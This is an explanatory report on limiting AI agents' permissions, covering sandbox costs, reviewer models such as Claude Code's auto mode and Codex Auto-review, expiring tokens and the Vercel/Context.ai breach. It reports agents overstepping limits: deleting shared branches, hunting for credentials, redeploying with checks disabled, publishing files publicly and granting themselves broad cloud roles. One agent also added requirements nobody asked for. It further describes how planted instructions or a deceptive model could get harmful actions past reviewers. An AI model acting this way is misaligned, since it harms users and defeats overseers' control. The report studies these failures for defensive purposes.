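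Results from a separate set of ordinary coding tasks give a better reason to doubt written rules. With the rules file, Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. The file required a special key on any request that could be repeated, to prevent duplicates, and Codex added that requirement where the task had not asked for it. Dhuri concedes that the file's wording supported this reading, but an enforced limit would not have depended on which agent read it. Dhuri alone did all the scoring, and each combination of agent, task and file ran only once.

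### What strict limits cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse coding agents perform under the kind of restrictions that companies impose. They ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on the 89 command-line tasks of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system. The second removed only the administrator rights. The third also limited the network to 205 domains used by developers, made most of the file system read-only and blocked ways to regain privileges. The agents were not told about the limits and discovered them when something failed.

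Every combination did worse at the strictest level. Success rates fell by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5), and the average cost of a task rose by between 16.0% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167.3% (Grok 4.5). Seven of the 89 tasks had become impossible, because they required something the policy forbids. Without those seven, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. The averages for the remaining 82 tasks show where the losses came from:

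| Outcome, % of runs | No limits | No administrator rights | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Most of the average loss in success came from removing administrator rights. Adding the network and file limits and the tighter privilege controls lowered average success by less than two more points. An organisation whose staff already work without administrator rights would therefore lose little by adding the other restrictions, at least on tasks that remain possible.

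The loss was also predictable from whether the benchmark's own reference solution still worked under the strictest policy. It did for 50 tasks, and agents' success on those barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). For the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution that complied, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could run the same check on its own routine work before tightening a policy.

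Davidovich and colleagues also examined why costs rose on two tasks, using one of the cheaper models. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source when the model could not download it. These workarounds stayed within the policy, but agents that hit the network block did so 10.5 times per run on average. A company should therefore expect its agents to try a boundary repeatedly.

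The study measured the drawbacks of the limits but not how much harm they prevented. It used one benchmark with three runs per task, and its authors advise against reading much into small differences between models. Agents that knew the policy in advance might waste less effort on approaches it blocks.

### The work of setting limits

The most common complaint about least privilege is that nobody has time to configure it, and there is some evidence that people don't configure it. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code, and identified 6,590 (almost one in ten) that take actions beyond what the user's task requires. The count comes from an automated detector that is good but not perfect.

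Much of the work of setting limits can be done once for many people. Codex users get a sandbox without configuring anything, and an administrator's policy covers a whole company. Limits on each recipient or record are harder to set because they differ from task to task. The practical solution is to let a model draft them, as Progent does, and accept some mistakes. Users will switch off limits that block too much legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluations of authorization systems should count the harmless actions they refuse and the burden on users, as well as the attacks they prevent.

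### Tasks nobody could specify in advance

The agent with the to-do list could not have predicted at the start that it would need Slack, so fixing its permissions then would have kept it from finishing the task. But permissions broad enough for any to-do list would also have let it forward the inbox.

Supporters of fixed limits reply that the ceiling on an agent's permissions can be fixed even when its plan is not. Noyan combines a ceiling for each role with a classifier that selects permissions for the current task. To prepare for testing this design, Noyan built a set of 600 invented workplace requests, each labelled with the permissions it needs. In the first version, 46 requests needed more than their role's ceiling allowed. Revising the requests and the company policy together reduced this to 3. Such a set can therefore expose gaps in a policy, but Noyan acknowledges that this doesn't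 show the architecture works.

Fixed limits reduce how often anyone has to decide on a request, but someone still has to rule on those that fall outside the current limits. These decisions may be few, since only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo required approval, but they are the hard ones. The to-do list and the planted instruction both reached the agent through email and called for more access, and the solver classed both as expansions. The user or a second model has to use judgement to tell them apart.

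### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose one of the approved records includes salaries. The assistant is allowed to read the record, write the draft and send the reviewed version to Alice. If the salaries end up in the report, the assistant has still done only what the table at the start of this section permits. The same can happen across agents when one can read confidential files and another can send mail. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) addresses this second case by analysing the permissions of all an organisation's agents together, before they run, to find combinations that need an approval step or a redesign.

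Some systems forbid combinations directly. Noyan's design derives these bans from company policy. Bounded Agents, a system described by Zhou and Zhang, records what has happened in a session and rejects any action that would complete a prohibited sequence. Its guarantee depends on someone having listed the right prohibitions and on the system checking actions one at a time, so agents working in parallel could break it.

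Such a ban would not protect the salaries, because the employee asked the agent to read records and send a report to an outsider. The system would have to track which data went into the report, or someone would have to read it before it was sent. This is the strongest objection to relying on fixed limits alone, since they can keep the report from reaching Bob far more reliably than they can determine what Alice should see.

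### When the limit itself fails

During 2026, AI developers disclosed several tests in which agents had exceeded their intended bounds. These cases support the argument for limits outside the model, since training had not kept the agents within bounds. But in some of them, the isolation, itself a fixed limit, was misconfigured or failed.

Dhuri's study had a small failure of this kind. The software that ran the agents left access keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them, and in one run OpenCode printed all four. No agent used another company's key. Dhuri had meant the environments to be isolated, and learned only from the records that they contained credentials they should not have.

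Limits need testing because a configuration file shows only what someone meant to block. Before every run, Davidovich and colleagues used software that attempted each forbidden operation, then tried to get around the restriction through nested programs and alternative network routes, and finally confirmed that permitted operations still worked. If a required check failed, they discarded the environment and started again. Codex has a narrower safeguard on macOS, where it does not run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the chosen policy.

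## The case for review by a second model

Many users switch off approval prompts they find tiresome or sandboxes they find too restrictive. Some developers therefore favour having a second model, instead of the user, decide whether to allow risky actions. They argue that users are better protected by a check they leave on than by a stricter one they turn off. The model judges each action against what the user asked for, so the user doesn't have to review it and nobody has to write a rule for it in advance.

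The evidence that people tire of prompts comes mostly from the agents' developers. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), John Hughes writes that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands should be approved. Saved settings are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node command, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

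OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its protections off. Each company published its findings to explain its own reviewer, and neither measured how much harm the loose settings caused.

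### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Claude Code allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and anything that the user's narrow allow rules cover. It sets aside rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. File edits inside the project run without review, since the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
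3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, connected tools and files outside the project.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-token answer, block or allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. An action that passes runs at once, so checking most actions takes very little compute. If the first stage flags an action, the same model reads the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. The second stage removes most of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first had caught.

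The reviewer's instructions include more than twenty block rules. Some prohibit destroying data, sending it outside, running code from unknown repositories or searching for usable credentials. Others prohibit weakening security, for example by disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions. The rest protect other people's work, for example by blocking direct changes to a project's main branch. A short list of exceptions permits routine cases, such as installing packages the project already declares. The reviewer checks the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user intended.

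The reviewer also has to judge an action by its effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates the script's contents. By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the agent is working in. A company has to list its servers and storage, or the reviewer will treat them as external.

### What the reviewer does not see

In the March design, the reviewer saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

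Anthropic withholds the agent's words from the reviewer so that the agent's justifications cannot influence the review. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, and a reviewer that read this could accept the claim. Planted instructions usually enter through tool results, so withholding those results keeps an attacker's text away from the reviewer. If the agent reads a file containing an instruction to post the project's secrets to a website and tries to do so, the reviewer can still detect that the user didn't request it, without being exposed to the file.

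Hughes reports that Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer different information. When the reviewer also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases of overreach. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The drawback is that the reviewer cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer cannot know whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. A newer block rule shows the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the reviewer blocks a forced deletion if the target is a variable whose value appeared only in earlier command output. The agent has to write out the full path before it can try again.

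A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like a planted instruction, the filter adds a warning and leaves the text in place. An attacker would have to get an instruction past this filter, get the agent to follow it, and have the reviewer approve the resulting action as both safe and wanted.

When an agent delegates work to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything in that instruction looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while the reviewer can still tell that the agent chose it. Versions before 2.1.178 lacked this check, according to Anthropic's September documentation. The reviewer also checks each of the subagent's actions and, when the subagent finishes, reads its whole history in case a planted instruction redirected it partway through. If that last check finds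 a problem, the first agent receives the results with a warning.

### "Clean up old branches"

In a case that Hughes adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, which may exist on the user's machine, the team's server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

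She had asked for some kind of deletion, so a reviewer that considered only whether the action served her goal would have allowed it. Auto mode's reviewer must decide whether she authorised this particular deletion. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and here the agent had chosen both the server and the pattern. Hughes writes that auto mode would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and she may have meant only her local branches.

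Whether a user has authorised an action can depend on how exactly they asked for it. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites history on the server. Asking an agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise one, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines overreach formally. If A is the set of actions that a prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, then an action *op* is overeager when

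op ∉ A, and op either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location.

Ordinary software can check the second half of this definition, but the reviewer has to judge the first half, because nobody writes down what a prompt authorises implicitly.

Anthropic has published several other cases of overreach. The first four below are illustrations from March of what auto mode should block, and the last three are actions it had blocked inside the company by August.

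| Situation | What the agent tried to do |
|---|---|
| A login failed partway through a task | Search settings and configuration files for other credentials |
| A user said "cancel my job" | Delete the job on a shared cluster whose name was the closest match |
| The agent wanted to share a script for debugging | Post it to GitHub Gist, a code-sharing service |
| A check failed before a deployment | Deploy again with the check turned off |
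| An upload to an internal drive failed | Publish the report on a public code-sharing site |
| A user asked for read-only access to billing | Assign a role with full control of the cloud account |
| A long session was under way | Stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and delete machines running training jobs |

In most of these cases, the agent met an obstacle or a gap in its instructions and used the most readily available option that worked. A fixed limit could have stopped some of these actions, such as the public upload. It would have been less likely to work in the "cancel my job" case, because the user may well have had permission to delete both jobs. Anthropic selected the cases, so they show what auto mode is for but not how reliably it works.

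### How auto mode changed after March

By August, Anthropic had added rules that the user's wishes cannot override. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is now a "hard deny", and a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command herself. Other dangerous actions are "soft" denials, which an exception or a specific request can override.

Even a hard denial relies on a model to read and apply it correctly. Anthropic directs administrators to use ordinary deny rules for actions that must never run, and Claude Code enforces those rules before the reviewer is involved. Soft denials are weaker still as company policy, because a developer can override her organisation's soft denial by adding an exception.

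The reviewer also receives more information than it did in March. Before the agent sends code to a repository, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak at another. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the reviewer whether there is any. Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the system. The changes restore some of the information the reviewer lost when Anthropic withheld tool results, and this information comes from Claude Code itself instead of the agent's account.

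The reviewer now also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions that the agent follows, so a team can write "never force push" once for both models. But the file is often kept in the repository, where someone other than the user may have written it. Anthropic does guard against this risk in a repository's settings, which cannot put a user into auto mode, as Soldani notes, and cannot supply rules for the reviewer.

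Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks deployments until she lifts the condition, even if the agent decides that she has finished her review. But the reviewer finds this instruction by rereading the conversation, so it loses the instruction if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message.

### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

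OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It applies only when the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox, and it sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues argue for separating the reviewer from the main agent because developers train the main agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Both models come from the same developer, though, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

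To show how this works in practice, Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| – approved | 713 |
| – denied, and the agent found a safer route | 4 |
| – denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests, but Auto-review did so for only three. The sandbox made an even larger difference by removing the need for any decision on almost 93% of the actions.

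The snapshot measures interruptions. It does not show how many of the 713 actions the reviewer approved, 99% of those it saw, were dangerous, or how many of the 7 it denied were harmless. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that the proportions depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up. A company with a tighter sandbox would send more requests to the reviewer. If too many of these are mundane, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox before loosening the reviewer's policy.

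The same guide describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate about the settings, because turning it on does not open the network or make more folders writable. But 713 actions in the snapshot crossed the boundary without a person's approval. If only the principal can extend an agent's authority, the authority for those actions came from the user's decision to let a model approve requests on her behalf. Codex users have to opt in to this. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks.

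### How the two designs differ

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, Sonnet 5 by September | GPT-5.4 Thinking in April |
| What it sees | The user's messages, `CLAUDE.md`, and tool calls other than simple lookups | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results |
| What it never sees | The agent's own words, and the raw results of its tools | The agent's hidden reasoning |
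| When refusals trigger a stop | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| What happens then | Prompts to the user resume | The agent's turn ends |

**What each reviewer can check.** Suppose one of the records used for Alice's report contained a planted instruction to send Bob a copy. A reviewer like auto mode's would see an email to Bob and a request that named only Alice. A reviewer like Auto-review's would also see the planted instruction, which it could recognise as an attack but which could also mislead it. If the employee had instead told the assistant to use the address in the client directory, Auto-review's reviewer would have the advantage, because it could confirm that the address came from there. Auto mode's would see only an address that the employee never mentioned.

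Neither reviewer checks everything the agent does. In one test in *Overeager Coding Agents*, a vague request to clean up a folder led Claude Code to delete all five files in it, including the only copy of some production credentials. In Codex, an agent with permission to edit the folder could delete those files inside the sandbox without triggering Auto-review. Claude Code's auto mode has a rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that in a recent version, file operations Claude Code already allows in the working directory skip the reviewer. Version control would not recover the credentials if, as is usual, their file had been kept out of it.

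Auto-review and auto mode treat the user's intent differently. Auto-review's reviewer rates an action's risk and the user's authorisation separately. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), a practitioner's guide, gives the example of a command to add an account to the administrators' group, which the reviewer denies because it rates the risk as high and the authorisation as low. In OpenAI's own deployment, the reviewer may approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. Auto mode applies its rules in order, so a clear request from the user can override a soft denial but not a hard one.

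An outside test shows how much weight auto mode gives to the user's words. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, used instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) to get the agent to propose particular calls, then recorded which ones auto mode allowed. When the researchers put the same instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This largely fits Anthropic's design, in which a specific request counts as consent. It also suggests a weakness, since text pasted in from elsewhere may carry the user's authority too.

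When the reviewer refuses an action, both Codex and Claude Code tell the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Codex also gives the agent the reviewer's reasons. Claude Code did so in March, but since version 2.1.208 the agent in most sessions receives only a fixed notice that the reviewer blocked the action. Reasons help an agent find an acceptable alternative, though they could also help it rephrase a bad request.

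A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve the blocked action herself. In Claude Code, she can select it from a list and retry it. In Codex, her approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if company policy does not let her override that kind of denial.

The limits on repeated refusals matter most when nobody is watching the agent. Under the March design, Claude Code ended an unattended run once refusals reached the limit. By September, it refused the action and let the agent continue. An unattended agent now loses less work to false alarms, but it also has more chances to find a harmful action that the reviewer will allow.

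### What the developers do not claim

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. When Anthropic launched auto mode, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the reviewer had too little information about the user's systems. It still recommended using isolated environments. In August, Anthropic was still advising people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

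Hughes reports that in Anthropic's March tests, auto mode's reviewer model missed 17% of a small set of real overreach cases. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, or treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is a serious limitation, because judging consent is the main thing a reviewer model is supposed to do better than a fixed rule.

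OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say the company is fixing these cases, but they do not expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

They also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. They recommend additional safeguards, including monitoring the model's written reasoning. Auto mode's reviewer ignores that reasoning by design, so a model cannot deceive it with a false explanation. The reviewer could still block a harmful action from a model that concealed its motives if the action broke a rule, but it would have no reason to block a series of actions that each looked ordinary.

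## The case for access that expires

Approval prompts, fixed limits and reviewer models control what an agent does while it works, but they don't necessarily revoke its access afterwards. A month after Alice received her report, the assistant may still be able to read the client's records and send mail.

Supporters of expiring access argue that the need for a permission ends with the task. If an employee gives an assistant access so that it can produce one report, that access should lapse unless someone renews it. A forgotten standing permission stays in force without anyone noticing, whereas an agent whose access has expired stops working until the employee needs it again and renews its access. Some permissions have to outlast a single task, and supporters want someone to review those regularly.

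Expiry limits how long access is available to a thief, a planted instruction or a forgotten agent. It does not make an agent any safer while its access lasts.

### Short-lived tokens

A service can check a token with the server that issued it on every request. A cancellation then takes effect at the next request, but requests fail whenever the issuing server is down. To avoid this, many services accept signed tokens that carry their own expiry time. The service checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuing server, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires.

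If such a token lasts L minutes and someone cancels it c minutes after issue, it works for another L − c minutes. A one-hour token cancelled after 5 minutes therefore works for 55 more. A five-minute token works for at most 5 minutes after cancellation, but the agent needs 12 of them an hour. If the cancellation is equally likely to come at any point in the token's life, the average delay is L/2:

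| Token lifetime | Longest delay after cancellation | Average delay | Tokens per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 12 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 60 |

Halving the delay doubles the number of tokens. The extra load is often manageable, since 1,000 agents with five-minute tokens would need 12,000 an hour, or between three and four a second. Dependence on the issuing server is a bigger drawback. If that server fails, every agent with a five-minute token stops within five minutes, whereas about half of those with one-hour tokens could continue for at least another 30 minutes.

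Even in five minutes, an agent that makes one request a second can make 300 requests, which may be enough to copy a folder of client records. In 55 minutes it could make 3,300.

Short-lived tokens also achieve little if a refresh token keeps renewing them automatically. The authorisation server has to check at each renewal that the grant is still in force, and the grant needs its own end date.

### Access issued for one task

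With just-in-time access, an agent has no permissions until a task begins, receives the ones that task needs, and loses them when the task ends. For Alice's report, the grant could end when the mail service accepts the message to Alice, when the employee cancels the task, or at six o'clock on Friday, whichever comes first. The deadline ends access if the assistant crashes and never finishes. The mail service should signal that the task is over, because a compromised assistant could keep its access by never reporting that it had finished.

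The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security When Authorization Outlives Intent* gives an example of an agent whose access doesn't end with its task. The task ends on day 10 and the employee behind it leaves on day 30, but the agent's token is valid for 90 days. The token works for 80 days after the task ends and 60 days after the employee leaves. The Alliance, an industry body, thinks a company should be able to show an auditor that it revoked the token on day 10. The token's expiry date would only show that the service followed its own rules.

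A grant can also run out after a certain number of actions. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give each grant a budget of protected actions instead of a deadline. For the report, that budget could include one email. The assistant could then wait all week for the reviewer's comments and still be unable to send a second email. But permission to send one email would never lapse if unused, so a company would probably want a deadline as well, which Zhang and Zhang's design allows.

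### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

In June 2025, Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a workspace where agents helped users build documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee grant this access.

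In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the product. On 19 April, after hearing from Vercel, it announced that the intruder had probably also stolen some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown, and appeared to have used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

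According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. These held customers' environment variables, settings that often contain keys and passwords. The attacker decrypted those that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials and warned that deleting a project or account would not be enough, because a stolen key might still open other systems. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

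Yagub Rahimov, who runs Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that the attacker had used a valid token exactly as its permissions allowed. He compared the case to the Salesloft-Drift breach of 2025, in which attackers used tokens stolen from an integration provider to enter hundreds of customers' systems.

It is unclear whether expiry would have prevented the Vercel breach, because neither company has said when the attacker used the token or how long it was valid. If the attacker used it within minutes of stealing it, even a very short lifetime might not have helped. *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (Agarwal, 2026) explains that an application authorised through Google keeps both its access tokens and its refresh tokens on its own servers, so an intruder there might have been able to renew a short-lived token.

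An end date on the grant itself would have helped if the employee had already stopped using the tool. Cancelling every user's tokens when the product closed would have blocked any later use, since closing a server does not cancel tokens that someone has already copied. Context.ai's statement does not mention cancelling them in March. A grant narrower than "Allow All" would have given the attacker less access regardless of timing.

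### What happens when a session ends

Delinea (2026), a survey released on 29 September, has some of the most detailed figures on how long agents keep their access. Delinea sells identity security software that controls what people, machines and agents can do and for how long, so it benefits if companies decide they need expiring access.

THE Journal's *Survey Identifies Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) gives the sample as 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 employees outside IT. They worked in eight countries, at organisations with at least 500 employees that were using or piloting AI. The leaders reported the following:

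| Practice at the leader's organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| Has a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access | 99.7% |
| Checks AI access against policy in real time | About 51% |
| Has a mechanism that ends AI access automatically when a session ends | 58% |
| Uses the employee's own permissions as the limit on an agent's access | 50% |

Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that the other 42% had no automatic way to remove access when a session ended. Some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule, and others rely on employees to disconnect their tools. In a separate finding, THE Journal reports that 42% of leaders said many agent credentials stay active until an audit. The two figures may not cover the same organisations.

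Even the 58% is probably too high, because a company could count itself in that group if its mechanism covered only some of its agents. Leaders were also describing their own organisations, and some may not know what every team has connected. The survey found that 87% had experienced or suspected an incident in which an AI tool reached sensitive data its task did not require, but it does not show that lasting access was the cause.

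An earlier survey suggests that some companies keep standing access because they see no other option. In March, Delinea (2026) reported from a survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers that 59% of organisations lacked a viable alternative to standing privileged access for agents and other machine accounts. Delinea sells such an alternative, so this finding deserves more caution than most.

### Reviews designed for employees

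An access review checks whether granted permissions are still needed. In a typical review, a manager receives a list of what each employee can access and confirms or removes each item. This works reasonably well for employees because the manager knows what they do, and the personnel department knows when they change jobs or leave.

Agents fit badly into the process companies use to review and remove employees' access. An agent has no leaving date to trigger the removal of its access, and no manager who knows its work. It may also get its permissions from whoever launched it. If an employee has moved from finance to sales and kept her old access, an agent that inherits her permissions can reach both departments' files, even if its only job is to summarise sales calls. A reviewer might approve all of the agent's access because it looks normal for the employee.

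The agent may not appear on the list. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a survey report, found that agents often borrow a person's identity or a shared one, so their ownership is fragmented. Only 36% of IT respondents in Delinea's September survey could always trace an agent's or tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it.

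In October, Delinea (2026) published a survey of 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the US and Britain, 879 of whom used AI in critical business applications. It reports that agents at "a sizable share" of organisations had kept operating after the person who deployed them left, though the announcement gives no percentage. Only 22% of respondents had a single named owner for each application, tracked in one system.

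Reviews are also slow compared with agents' work. If a company reviews access every 13 weeks, and the need for a permission can end at any time in between, an unneeded permission stays in place for six and a half weeks on average, even though an agent may have needed it for only ten minutes. Reviews are therefore better suited to permissions that are meant to last, and expiry can handle temporary ones.

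A useful review of the assistant's access would show four things:

| Item | Example | What the reviewer can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The employee who asked for the report | Whom to ask, and whether she still works there |
| Purpose | "Report for Alice, due Friday" | Whether the reason for the access still exists |
| Last use | Records read on Thursday, mail sent on Friday | Whether the access has gone dormant |
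| Permissions never used | Write access to the client's folder | Whether to remove them |

The record of which permissions an agent uses needs some interpretation. The agent may still need a permission it has never used, for example to prepare the annual accounts, and it may not need one it uses daily because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a different plan might work without it. Stating the purpose of each permission helps reviewers judge both cases.

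Reviewers can also approve a list without reading it, as users do with prompts. Removing any permission that nobody renews would make this less harmful, because a reviewer who ignored the list would end access instead of extending it. Someone then has to act on a review's findings. In Delinea's finance survey, 26% of respondents had access problems that recurred in consecutive years, and 25% had findings open for at least three years.

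Reviewers can't check a connection they don't know about. In the September survey, 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. After its breach, Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so administrators at other organizations could check whether their staff had connected it.

### Continuous authorisation

An agent's token may stop being appropriate before it expires. The security organisation OWASP describes an agent that gets approval for a purchase and then uses the earlier token to complete it, even though the user's spending limit has since been reduced. Continuous authorisation addresses this by checking during the task whether the conditions for the agent's authority still hold.

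Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, bases these checks on evidence about the agent. The principal first sets a ceiling on its authority. How much of that the agent can use at time t depends on evidence such as test results, security checks and observations of its behaviour. A piece of evidence e counts only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

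where Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. In other words, the evidence must still be sound, and it must apply to present conditions.

Suppose tests have shown that a trading agent performs well in normal markets, and the market then becomes extremely volatile. The test results are still genuine but no longer apply, so the system can no longer support the claim that the agent is fit to trade on its own. The company's policy determines what authority the agent loses, even though the model, its credentials and the policy itself have not changed. The agent might have to trade smaller amounts, ask a person to approve each order, or only make recommendations. If new evidence supports wider authority, the agent can regain it, up to the ceiling.

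Each change in authority also increases a version number, which Shajari calls an epoch. In one example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. The software that submits orders rejects this one because its epoch is out of date, and the order then needs a new approval. An action that has already started is harder to stop.

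This approach could also ease the trade-off between long-lived and short-lived tokens. Shajari points to an existing standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which lets cooperating services send each other security signals. A service that receives such a signal can reduce an agent's access before its token expires.

For the design to work, someone has to specify in advance what each piece of evidence depends on, and the system has to detect when those conditions change. It also keeps a single epoch for all of an agent's authority, so a lower trading limit would invalidate pending actions that have nothing to do with trading. Shajari, an independent researcher, tested a prototype only on simulated trading. The prototype reduced and restored authority as intended, which shows that the mechanism can work, but the tests don't show how well it would handle changes nobody had planned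 for.

### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

Many companies expect to give agents more freedom as they prove reliable. Zhang and Zhang accept this as long as good performance can never raise the upper limit. In their July 2026 design, a grant fixes a ceiling B, an initial set of permissions within it, and a list of changes to the agent or task that the grant can survive. As the work proceeds, the software may propose a new set of permissions. A monitor that the agent cannot alter then applies the rule

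Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

where Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the proposed set and Pₜ is what the agent receives. It can give up permissions at any time. To gain any, it must meet the evidence conditions in the grant, and it cannot go beyond B unless the user issues a new grant.

For Alice's report, the most the assistant could ever be permitted to do might be to read the records, write the draft and send one message to Alice. It would start with only the first two permissions, and gain permission to send the message once the reviewing agent had approved the draft. It could not earn permission to write to Bob, however many good reports it produced.

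Zhang and Zhang also note that if a coding agent runs the tests that unlock further permissions, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to fake the results. The ceiling, B, is then the only firm limit, so a company should set it on the assumption that the agent might obtain all of it. A tighter guarantee needs evidence that the agent cannot produce, such as an outside evaluation or a new signature from a person.

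The list of permitted changes addresses a problem that deadlines and ceilings cannot solve. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that a user has authorised to diagnose a failed test. The agent saves text from an untrusted tool as a rule for future work, replaces a local test with one that uses the network, and hands the next stage to a subagent that releases software. All of this could happen before a one-hour token expires, and the agent would no longer be the one the user assessed. If these changes are not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant, even if every action so far has stayed within the ceiling.

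When an agent moves from testing code to publishing it, its mistakes start to affect other people, even if its model and tools stay the same. A system that checks only for changes to the agent would miss this change in task. Cancelling the grant after any change would catch it, but would also interrupt harmless work, such as saving a routine note.

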